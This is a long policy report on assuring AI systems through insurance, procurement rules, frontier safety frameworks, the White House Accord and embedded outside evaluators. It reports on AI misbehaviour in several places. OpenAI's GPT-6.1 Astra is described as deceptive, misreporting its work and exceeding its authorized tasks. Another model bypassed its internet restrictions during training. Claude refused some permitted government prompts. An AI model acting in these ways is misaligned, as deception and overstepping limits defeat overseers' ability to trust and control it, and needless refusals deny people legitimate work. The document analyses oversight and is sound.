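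Even if the agents had passed all 5,000 simulations, and the simulations were independent, the error rate could still be as high as 0.06 per cent by the rule of three. ElevenLabs' customers run more than three million voice agents. If each handled one call a day, that rate would mean up to 1,800 errors a day. An insurer can cover these errors if a typical one costs $10, since the yearly total would be about $6.6 million, but not if some cost $1 million each.

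Schellman, an assessment firm, collects the audit evidence and writes detailed reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate (Schellman, 2026). A second firm therefore sees the evidence, but AIUC still decides whether to certify and gains from issuing more certificates. Weil's argument for using insurers as assessors depends on the assessor paying the claims when it misses a danger. According to AIUC's announcement, "leading insurers" offer the cover, so anyone relying on the certificate should ask how much of each claim AIUC itself would pay.

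Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, takes a different approach with a policy called aiSure. According to the website Agent Insured, the policy has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018 and is parametric, meaning that the insurer pays when an agreed measurement crosses a threshold. For example, Larch might guarantee that its agent finds 95 per cent of the faults in a set of test programs, and the insurer might pay Larch's customers if the rate fell below 90 per cent. The test results would then determine both what the cover costs and whether there is a claim.

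A parametric policy, which pays out based on a test result, avoids arguments about negligence. But the result can depend on the scoring rules, as it did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The policy would have to set those rules in advance and specify who runs the test, because the insurer and the customer would both have a financial stake in the score.

Armilla, another specialist, sells cover on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Insure Your Agent, a website about this kind of insurance, says Armilla's limit is $25 million per event and its backers include Chaucer and Axis Capital. According to Mondaq, such specialists combine an independent evaluation of a model with liability cover designed for AI failures. The insurer wants to see testing methods, performance records and a procedure for dealing with problems. A general promise to use AI responsibly is not enough. A $25 million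 limit would cover the $20 million theft from the bank, but it would cover many such thefts in the same year only if the policy allowed repeated claims.

Other products depend less on tests. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. It covers injury caused by AI-controlled machines, damage caused by AI-written instructions, and claims over AI-written advertising. The Verisk forms exclude much of this. QBE, an Australian insurer, covers some fines under the EU's AI Act, but only if the customer can show that it complied with the Act's governance rules. Whether the insurer pays therefore depends on evidence prepared for the regulator. This condition may make the cover less useful, since a company that can prove its compliance is less likely to be fined.

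Cowbell, an American insurer, plans to offer a policy from January 2027 for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. The policy covers losses when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. To claim, a business would presumably have to show what authority it had given the agent, which is hard without written permissions and reliable logs. The policy could therefore encourage better records even if nobody audits the business first.

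The wording of all these policies matters as much as the testing. Bloomberg Law warns that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If Larch insured version 3.2 of its agent and then released version 3.3, the cover might stop applying on the day of the update, just as the laboratory's conclusion did. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches a particular answer, so an insurer could use that clause to refuse many of the claims the customer bought the policy to cover. Before paying the premium, Larch should ask the insurer what evidence would satisfy it.

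### Whether insurers make their clients safer

The argument for using insurers to improve AI safety depends on insurers reducing losses as well as paying for them. Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers reduce losses.

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can do much of a regulator's work, and sometimes do it better. An insurer can charge risky customers more, refuse to cover the riskiest, inspect premises and require safety equipment. It also loses money when it gets these decisions wrong, whereas a government inspector normally doesn't.

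Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, argued that insurers have weaker reasons and fewer means to reduce risk than this suggests. An insurer can often make money by charging more for a risk or excluding it, without reducing it. Improving a customer's safety costs money, and a competitor gets the benefit if the customer switches the next year. In the example, an insurer that spent $200,000 to make a careless customer careful would save $500,000 in expected claims if the customer stayed for a year. But if it had to lower the premium by $500,000 to keep the customer, it would lose the $200,000.

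Competition can also weaken the demand for audits. When insurers have plenty of capital and compete for customers, an insurer that insists on a $300,000 audit may lose business to one that asks for a two-page form. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that common standards help by setting a minimum that insurers expect of every applicant. Such standards help only while most insurers keep to them.

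Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to AI insurance, because it also involves software, attackers who adapt and failures that can spread through shared suppliers. Its early record supports sceptics who doubt that insurers will reward safer companies with lower prices. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined the policies and pricing rules that American insurers had filed with state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, or set prices mainly by a company's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated ones adjusted prices for the company's security measures. A company with excellent security could therefore pay much the same as a careless competitor, so the price gave neither a reason to improve.

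After ransomware attacks caused heavy losses around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, in which a user needs a second proof of identity besides a password. This is the best example of cyber insurers changing what their customers do. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims, and found that some security measures were associated with fewer incidents. This suggests that insurers can collect information that predicts losses even with a questionnaire.

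Neither development proves that insurance made companies safer. Companies that answer a questionnaire well may have better staff and more money, and might have had fewer incidents anyway. Many would also have adopted multi-factor authentication on their own after seeing what ransomware did to others. No study like the Gujarat experiment on factories has compared similar companies whose insurers did and did not demand better security.

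*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the answer depends on the type of customer, risk, insurer and market. Relevant factors include how frequent, large and predictable the losses are, and how quickly the risk changes. By these criteria, insurers have a better chance of improving ordinary business agents than frontier models. Thousands of firms use similar agents for customer service, and the agents' mistakes are frequent enough to count and mostly small enough to insure. An insurer of frontier developers would have a handful of customers and almost no claims to learn from, and it could face a loss too large to pay.

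An insurer could test how audits affect ordinary businesses' claims by giving a random half of its new customers a free audit and a discount for fixing what the auditor found, then comparing the two groups' claims. If audits cut the yearly chance of a loss from 2 to 1 per cent, the insurer would need about 2,300 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year.

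## Government and corporate purchasing

A buyer can refuse a risky product outright, whereas an insurer may simply charge more to cover it. Governments can also change what they require of suppliers without passing a law. In October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, put new AI contract terms into effect and left formal rulemaking for later.

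### Where evidence enters a purchase

Suppose a federal agency that pays benefits wants Larch's coding agent to update its payment software. It can ask for evidence at six points.

| Stage | What the agency can require | Who checks | If the evidence is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market entry | An authorisation or certificate that every bidder must hold | An accredited assessor, before the tender | Larch cannot bid |
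| Scoring of bids | Test results and safety documents, compared with rivals' | The agency's purchasing team | Larch loses marks |
| Warranties | A promise, such as that no password will leave the sealed environment | Often nobody, until something goes wrong | The agency claims damages or a repair |
| Acceptance test | Success on the agency's own software and connections | Agency staff, or a laboratory they hire | The agency withholds payment |
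| Monitoring | Logs, incident reports and notice of updates | Agency staff, if they have the time and skill | The agency suspends use |
| Termination | Proof that Larch broke an important term | The agency, then a court if Larch objects | Larch loses the contract |

A low price can outweigh a safety score. If price counts for 50 per cent of the marks and safety for 20, and Larch scores 90 on safety against a rival's 50, Larch gains 8 points overall. The rival can cancel that lead by scoring 16 marks higher on price. Making a minimum safety standard a condition of entry stops a low price from making up for failing the standard, but it gives bidders no reason to exceed it.

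A warranty is easy for the agency to request, and it means the agency won't have to prove negligence later. If Larch promises that no password will leave the sealed environment and one does, Larch has broken the contract even if it was careful. But the agency learns nothing about the agent from the warranty until the promise is broken.

Acceptance tests can catch problems that a general assessment would miss. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners later worked with the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Testing Claude on a few hundred of the CDC's real prompts would probably have revealed the refusals before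 anyone depended on it.

### What US agencies must ask for

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In April 2025, its director, Russell Vought, issued the main memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to obtain effective and trustworthy AI promptly and at reasonable cost. The memorandum covers a purchase from market research to the end of the contract, including how agencies monitor performance and avoid depending on one vendor, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*.

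A companion memorandum, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI once they have it. Agencies must stop using a "high-impact" system that does not meet minimum practices, and must offer remedies or appeals to people its decisions affect, as The National Law Review explains. If they waive a requirement, they must publish the reason.

In December 2025 a further memorandum, M-26-04, set rules for large language models, the kind of AI inside Larch's agent. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from vendors:

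- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- guides that help customers use the product properly;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the memorandum's principles.

Those principles are that a model should be truthful and ideologically neutral. An agency that wants more evidence can ask the vendor for its own bias tests and how it ran them, but M-26-04 does not require an outside assessor. Larch could satisfy it without testing whether its agent obeys hidden instructions. Hickok (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable".

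Memorandum M-26-04 gives the documents some legal force. Under it, agencies should make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. The Department of Energy (2026) has made the policy mandatory for its own purchases. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and it is not binding for national security systems.

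GSA's contract clause lets the government run its own automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and suspend use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the outputs less accurate. Such notice would help Larch's customers know when an assessment has gone out of date.

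The contractor must also report a material breach of the clause within 72 hours of learning about it and provide a record of the steps an agent took, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. These records would help an agency reconstruct how a password leaked. They summarize the recorded steps but don't include the model's internal reasoning.

GSA narrowed the clause after two rounds of comments. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it now applies only when a language model is a material feature of what the government buys and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause would generally not apply if Larch used a model only in its back office.

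The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has specialists who test frontier models. They examined ChatGPT Agent, for example, but developers work with them voluntarily. M-26-04 gives CAISI no role, so an agency can buy a model that CAISI has never tested. GSA could ask CAISI to design the automated assessments that the GSA clause permits, so that each agency would not have to design its own.

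| US rule | What the vendor supplies | Does it require an outside assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | What each agency writes into the contract | No, though an agency can ask for one |
| M-26-04 | Three kinds of document and a way for users to give feedback, plus its own bias tests if the agency asks | No |
| GSA clause | Notices, records and access for government tests | No, but the government may test the model itself |
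| FedRAMP, for cloud services | A report from an accredited assessor | Yes, on the security of the service, not the behaviour of the model |

Some members of Congress want stricter conditions. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer has introduced a bill to have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, because he thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The June 2026 executive order made such reviews voluntary. Another of his bills would stop agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Agencies can apply a ban based on origin without safety tests, but they learn nothing from it about the products they can still buy.

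### FedRAMP as a precedent

The US government set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to assess the security of the same cloud services. A company hires an accredited assessor, which tests the service against a published list of controls, such as encryption and access rights. The list has 323 controls at the "moderate" level and 410 at the "high" level. An agency reviews the assessor's report and decides whether to authorise the service, and other agencies can then rely on the same report. The company scans for weaknesses every month, and an assessor returns every year.

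The saving comes from reuse. If the assessment costs Larch $1.5 million and 20 agencies use it, the cost is $75,000 per agency. Separate assessments at $300,000 each would cost $6 million in total, and Larch's engineers would answer the same questions 20 times.

Reuse took years to become normal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2019 that authorisations had risen from 390 to 926 in about two years. Yet 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed still sometimes used cloud services that had not gone through FedRAMP. A 2022 law directs agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate, but each agency still decides for itself whether to use a service.

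The process was also slow and expensive. Authorisation often took more than a year, and in 2024 GAO found that cost estimates ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million. A company usually needed an agency to sponsor it, so start-ups struggled to get the authorisation they needed to win their first federal customer. In 2025 GSA began a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, which removes the need for a sponsor and replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks.

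An AI version could also have agencies share reports, but not all of the conclusions would apply to every agency. Two agencies can often rely on the same finding about how a service encrypts data, but Larch's clean result in the sealed environment would not cover a connection to the benefits agency's payment system. A sensible scheme would share the tests of the model and leave each agency to test its own connections.

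Under FedRAMP, too, the company chooses and pays its assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed in pollution auditing. But a FedRAMP assessor checks a published list of controls, which leaves less room to be lenient than a general question about whether a model is safe.

Existing reports can also be used to support claims that they don't cover. According to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), GSA's clause lets a contractor show that it has checked a subcontractor with the subcontractor's own statements and existing FedRAMP, audit or certification material. That is reasonable for data security, the clause's main subject, but a FedRAMP report on the company that hosts a model is not evidence about whether the model obeys hidden instructions.

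### Britain, the EU and San José

The British government's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, first published in 2020, advise departments to assess the data and the risks before inviting bids and to plan for testing throughout the contract. The guidelines are not legally binding.

The EU's model contract clauses for AI are voluntary terms that public buyers can attach to a contract. The full version follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a lighter version covers other systems. The supplier promises to manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight, and the buyer gets a right to audit. The clauses don't cover acceptance, payment or liability, so the buyer still has to write the acceptance test, set the payment terms and decide who pays when the system fails.

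San José, California, leads the GovAI Coalition, through which hundreds of public agencies share AI policies and contract templates. Vendors fill in the coalition's AI FactSheet, a standard form covering what a system does, how its developer trained it and how well it performs. The form lets a small city without AI specialists know what to ask and compare vendors' answers, but it does not require anyone to verify them.

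The EU clauses give buyers the strongest right to audit of the three, but few cities could afford to use it. The cheapest frontier audit costs about $300,000, which may be more than the city is paying for the product. If 30 members of a group like the GovAI Coalition shared one audit, each would pay about $10,000.

### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

Buyers sometimes use their power to seek fewer restrictions on AI rather than more safety. In 2026 the US Department of Defense (also known as the Department of War) tried to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to remove two restrictions on the use of Claude.

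Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defence Department barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include a similar term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

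Hegseth replied that the department had other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would not have a veto over it. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. The department then formally designated it as such under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results.

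In August the California court ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism of the government, and that one of the designations also violated the statute it was issued under. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. The court accepted that the department could choose its own vendor, but not that it could impose these wider penalties.

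On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1. The statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), defines risk more broadly. The majority held that the government did not have to show bad intent, and that it could reasonably worry about a model refusing to cooperate during a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. The majority also concluded that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)).

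On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Unless the FASCSA ruling changes, the department can direct its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for it. The other designation remains blocked.

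The department had a legitimate concern about reliability, because an army needs to be able to predict when its software will refuse an order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential vendor keeps control over lawful uses. The appeals court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency.

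An acceptance test could address part of this. The department and Anthropic could agree on a set of permitted tasks, run the model on them and set a maximum refusal rate. But the two sides disagreed about who decides which tasks to permit, which a test cannot settle.

Favourable assessments did not protect Anthropic either. The department had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 the department and GSA authorised Claude for work at FedRAMP's high level. Both approvals came while the two restrictions were in place. The approvals were evidence that Claude met security requirements, but they did not oblige the department to accept Anthropic's terms.

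People outside the department also could not easily check whether it obeyed the restrictions. The restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used the model. Limits of this kind depend on the buyer's honesty unless there is an inspector or a record that someone independent can read.

One dispute with a military buyer does not show how often customers press for fewer safeguards. GSA's clause discourages weaker guardrails by making vendors report them. But GSA's first draft, in March, would also have required a licence for any lawful government purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to other suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question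 of whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would count as a supply chain risk. A developer that expects such a designation has a reason to drop a restriction before negotiations start.

### What corporate buyers ask for

The bank that wants Larch's agent will probably begin by sending Larch a security questionnaire. Often nobody checks the answers. If 200 customers a year send different forms and each form takes ten hours to complete, Larch spends 2,000 hours on them, about as much as one full-time employee works in a year. That is one reason vendors offer a standard report or certificate instead.

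The usual report in the United States is SOC 2, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, areas such as privacy and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report is more useful to buyers because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

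A Type 2 report might show Larch's two early approvals if the accountants sampled those releases, but it would not show that the agent gave away a password in 4 of 500 tests, because SOC 2 does not require anyone to attack the model. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that Larch has a system for managing AI risks. The standard sets no maximum failure rate, so a company can be certified even if its agent fails far more often than the bank would accept.

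Each document's scope may also be limited to one product or part of the company, so the bank should check that it includes the agent. The bank should then ask for the test figures and a trial on its own systems, since neither document supplies these.

Many buyers can't get this information because their vendor did not build the model. If the bank bought the agent from a reseller, the reseller would know only what Larch chose to share. Even the US government has this difficulty, as Vought acknowledged that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. A reseller should secure the right to receive test results and notices of changes in its own contract with the developer before promising them to a customer.

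### Requiring audits and insurance in public contracts

Brundage and colleagues want governments to strengthen demand for audits and insurance, and public contracts are one way to do this. An agency could buy only from frontier developers that had passed an AAL-1 audit in the past year and carried insurance that expressly covers AI. The agency would receive the audit report and could refuse to pay, so the findings would have a consequence that many voluntary audits lack.

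A government buyer could also correct a weakness in FedRAMP by choosing the assessor itself and adding the fee to the contract price. No study has tested whether this arrangement makes AI safer, but the Gujarat experiment is a good reason to try it.

The agency should word its insurance requirement carefully, because a certificate of insurance usually states the limit but not every exclusion. Larch could show the agency a $10 million policy that excludes AI. The contract should therefore require a policy that names the AI agent and covers its later versions. The agency also has to ask for an amount that insurers will sell. Armilla's $25 million limit would be a realistic ceiling for many contracts, but no company could bid if the agency demanded $100 billion of catastrophe cover.

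Whether developers accept these terms depends on the cost. If Larch earns a 20 per cent profit on $20 million of federal sales, it makes $4 million and can afford a $300,000 audit. On sales of $2 million, it makes $400,000, and the audit would take three-quarters of that. It would help if agencies shared one audit, and small companies that build on another developer's model could rely on that developer's audit for the model itself.

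Even a well-written procurement rule would not cover some of the most important developers. A company that sells only to consumers or foreign customers could ignore it. A company that gives its model away might also be able to, since M-26-04 already exempts models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence.

Large developers may also care little about any one contract. Anthropic's agreement with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million over two years, while its share sale in 2026 raised more than $107 billion. A developer of that size could give up a contract to avoid an audit it disliked. The government has much more influence when its terms also bind its contractors. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The government could use that influence to require audits, but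 in this case it used it against a company that wanted to keep two restrictions.

An AI system may put other people at greater risk than its buyer. When a public agency buys a system to allocate housing assistance, a mistake can leave an applicant without a home while the agency meets its budget. The applicant did not write the contract and usually cannot enforce its warranties. An agency can require tests of how the system treats applicants, publish the results and offer appeals, as M-25-21 requires for high-impact systems. But if an attacker uses a frontier model to harm people who have no connection with the agency, those people have no contract to rely on and need a regulator or a court to act for them.

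## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

A developer's own promises have to settle what it must do about a bad test result when no law or contract does. A company can write promises faster and in more detail than a legislature can pass a law, but it can also withdraw them.

### From a test result to a release decision

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a result reaches a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023, describes a two-stage process. The developer first tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If the model does, the developer then adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed.

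Suppose Larch worries that its next model could break into computer networks. Under its framework, a model that gets into more than 10 per cent of Larch's practice networks needs extra safeguards. The model gets into 9 of 60, or 15 per cent, so Larch adds a filter that refuses requests to attack a network. Hired attackers fail to get past the filter in 400 tries, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1 per cent. The framework permits release at that level, but only once the head of safety signs off.

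If the model had got into 4 networks instead of 9, the measured rate would have been 7 per cent, but the true rate could have been as high as 16 per cent. A framework needs a rule for results like this, or managers who want to release the model will treat them as a pass. The Forum notes that outsiders who rerun a developer's tests often focus on results near a threshold.

Outsiders can also test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. OpenAI had outside teams test GPT-5 for deception, long periods of independent work, laboratory planning and hacking, in addition to its own tests under its Preparedness Framework. The Forum suggests that a few targeted checks may be enough for a model far below any threshold. This saves scarce assessors for the most dangerous models, but it usually relies on the developer's own test of how far below the threshold a model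 is. If that test underestimates the model's capabilities, the developer may not order the outside check that could have caught the mistake.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but shelved the release on 28 September because of internal test results. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also went beyond its authorized tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

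Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The new model was less likely to give up before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness", but an agent that keeps trying when blocked may also ignore a limit that exists for a good reason. If Larch's agent can't open a file, for example, a persistent version might look for another employee's password.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed on its behaviour, unlike the usual case in which a dangerous capability crosses a threshold. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and OpenAI released it with limits on its cyber abilities. A filter can block a request to attack a network, but it is less useful against an agent that misreports ordinary work. OpenAI therefore plans to find out what made the model worse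 and keep refining it.

The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they would do so reliably. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not report which ones, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard if a rival had just overtaken it. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so the delay probably cost it less than it would have cost a company with nothing else to sell.

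Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Models that only its staff use can still cause harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and the company may take time to act on a warning about them. On 20 September, when a different OpenAI model bypassed its internet restrictions during training, the monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports.

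### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for a model's capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors (Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*). The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models.

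Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. For example, if the leading model had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe when built by Anthropic and a 3 per cent chance when built by a rival, a pause that gave the rival the lead would triple the risk.

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But Anthropic's argument against pausing alone depends on its own judgement that it is the safer company. If a rival also judges itself safer, neither will pause, even if both models are too dangerous to build.

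Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment causing alarm. The condition about competitors also weakens the commitment when it matters most. The old pledge was valuable because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company. Stopping hurts most in a close race, but under the new policy a close race is a reason not to stop.

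If Anthropic no longer expected to keep the pledge, customers and regulators were better off with an open withdrawal. But anyone who relies on such a pledge needs protection against its withdrawal. An insurer that gave Larch a discount for promising to pause could name the version of Larch's safety policy in the contract and require notice of any change. California's SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic's withdrawal, because it lets developers amend their frameworks.

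The Risk Reports have had at least one serious outside review. In May, METR (2026) examined the section on AI research in Anthropic's February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used its model. METR considered this little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Public criticism from an outside reviewer is an improvement on a company assessing itself, but the review did not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

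### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. On 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed on dates for implementing these controls, according to Reuters.

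| Layer | What the companies promised | What the Accord leaves open | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking | How good the controls must be | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Whether the team can stop a release | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
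| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what independence means, how to test and whether to publish | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | What to do about a serious finding | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies will hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so the auditors may begin with no agreed standards to check against. The standards are also "internal", so each company may write its own and be audited only against those, as in Illinois.

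Neither the Accord nor the December statement names an auditor. OpenAI counts its four outside assessors towards meeting the Accord, but their first assignments, as ITPro describes them, mostly concern whether its models behave as intended and whether monitors detect it when they don't. The Accord also covers biological and chemical dangers, so OpenAI would need to extend the assessors' work or hire others.

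The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no penalties. A company that missed a deadline would break no law, though it could face a deception claim if it falsely advertised that it had met the deadline. The National Law Review notes that because the Accord does not require publication, the public may have to rely on companies' own accounts of their audits. It still sees value in the board committee, because directors can oversee managers who want to release a model despite unresolved risks. This oversight depends on the directors seeing the auditor's full report rather than a summary by those managers.

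### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI made a more demanding promise before the Accord. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give the evaluators "employee-like access".

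Anthropic has come closer to this than OpenAI. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators and the four evaluators that OpenAI announced a month later have less access.

| Developer | Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
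|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months; approved employees |
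| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Reuters reported that both developers initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later agreed that it could not veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

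Apollo's agreement with OpenAI puts an extra restriction on publishing what employees tell Apollo. For example, if an engineer said that colleagues had switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, such as from the logs. According to the terms that Zvi quotes, if OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so a careful reader would know that information was missing without knowing what it was.

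**Access to staff.** In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals may make other employees reluctant to talk to assessors. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management therefore can't raise it with Apollo in confidence.

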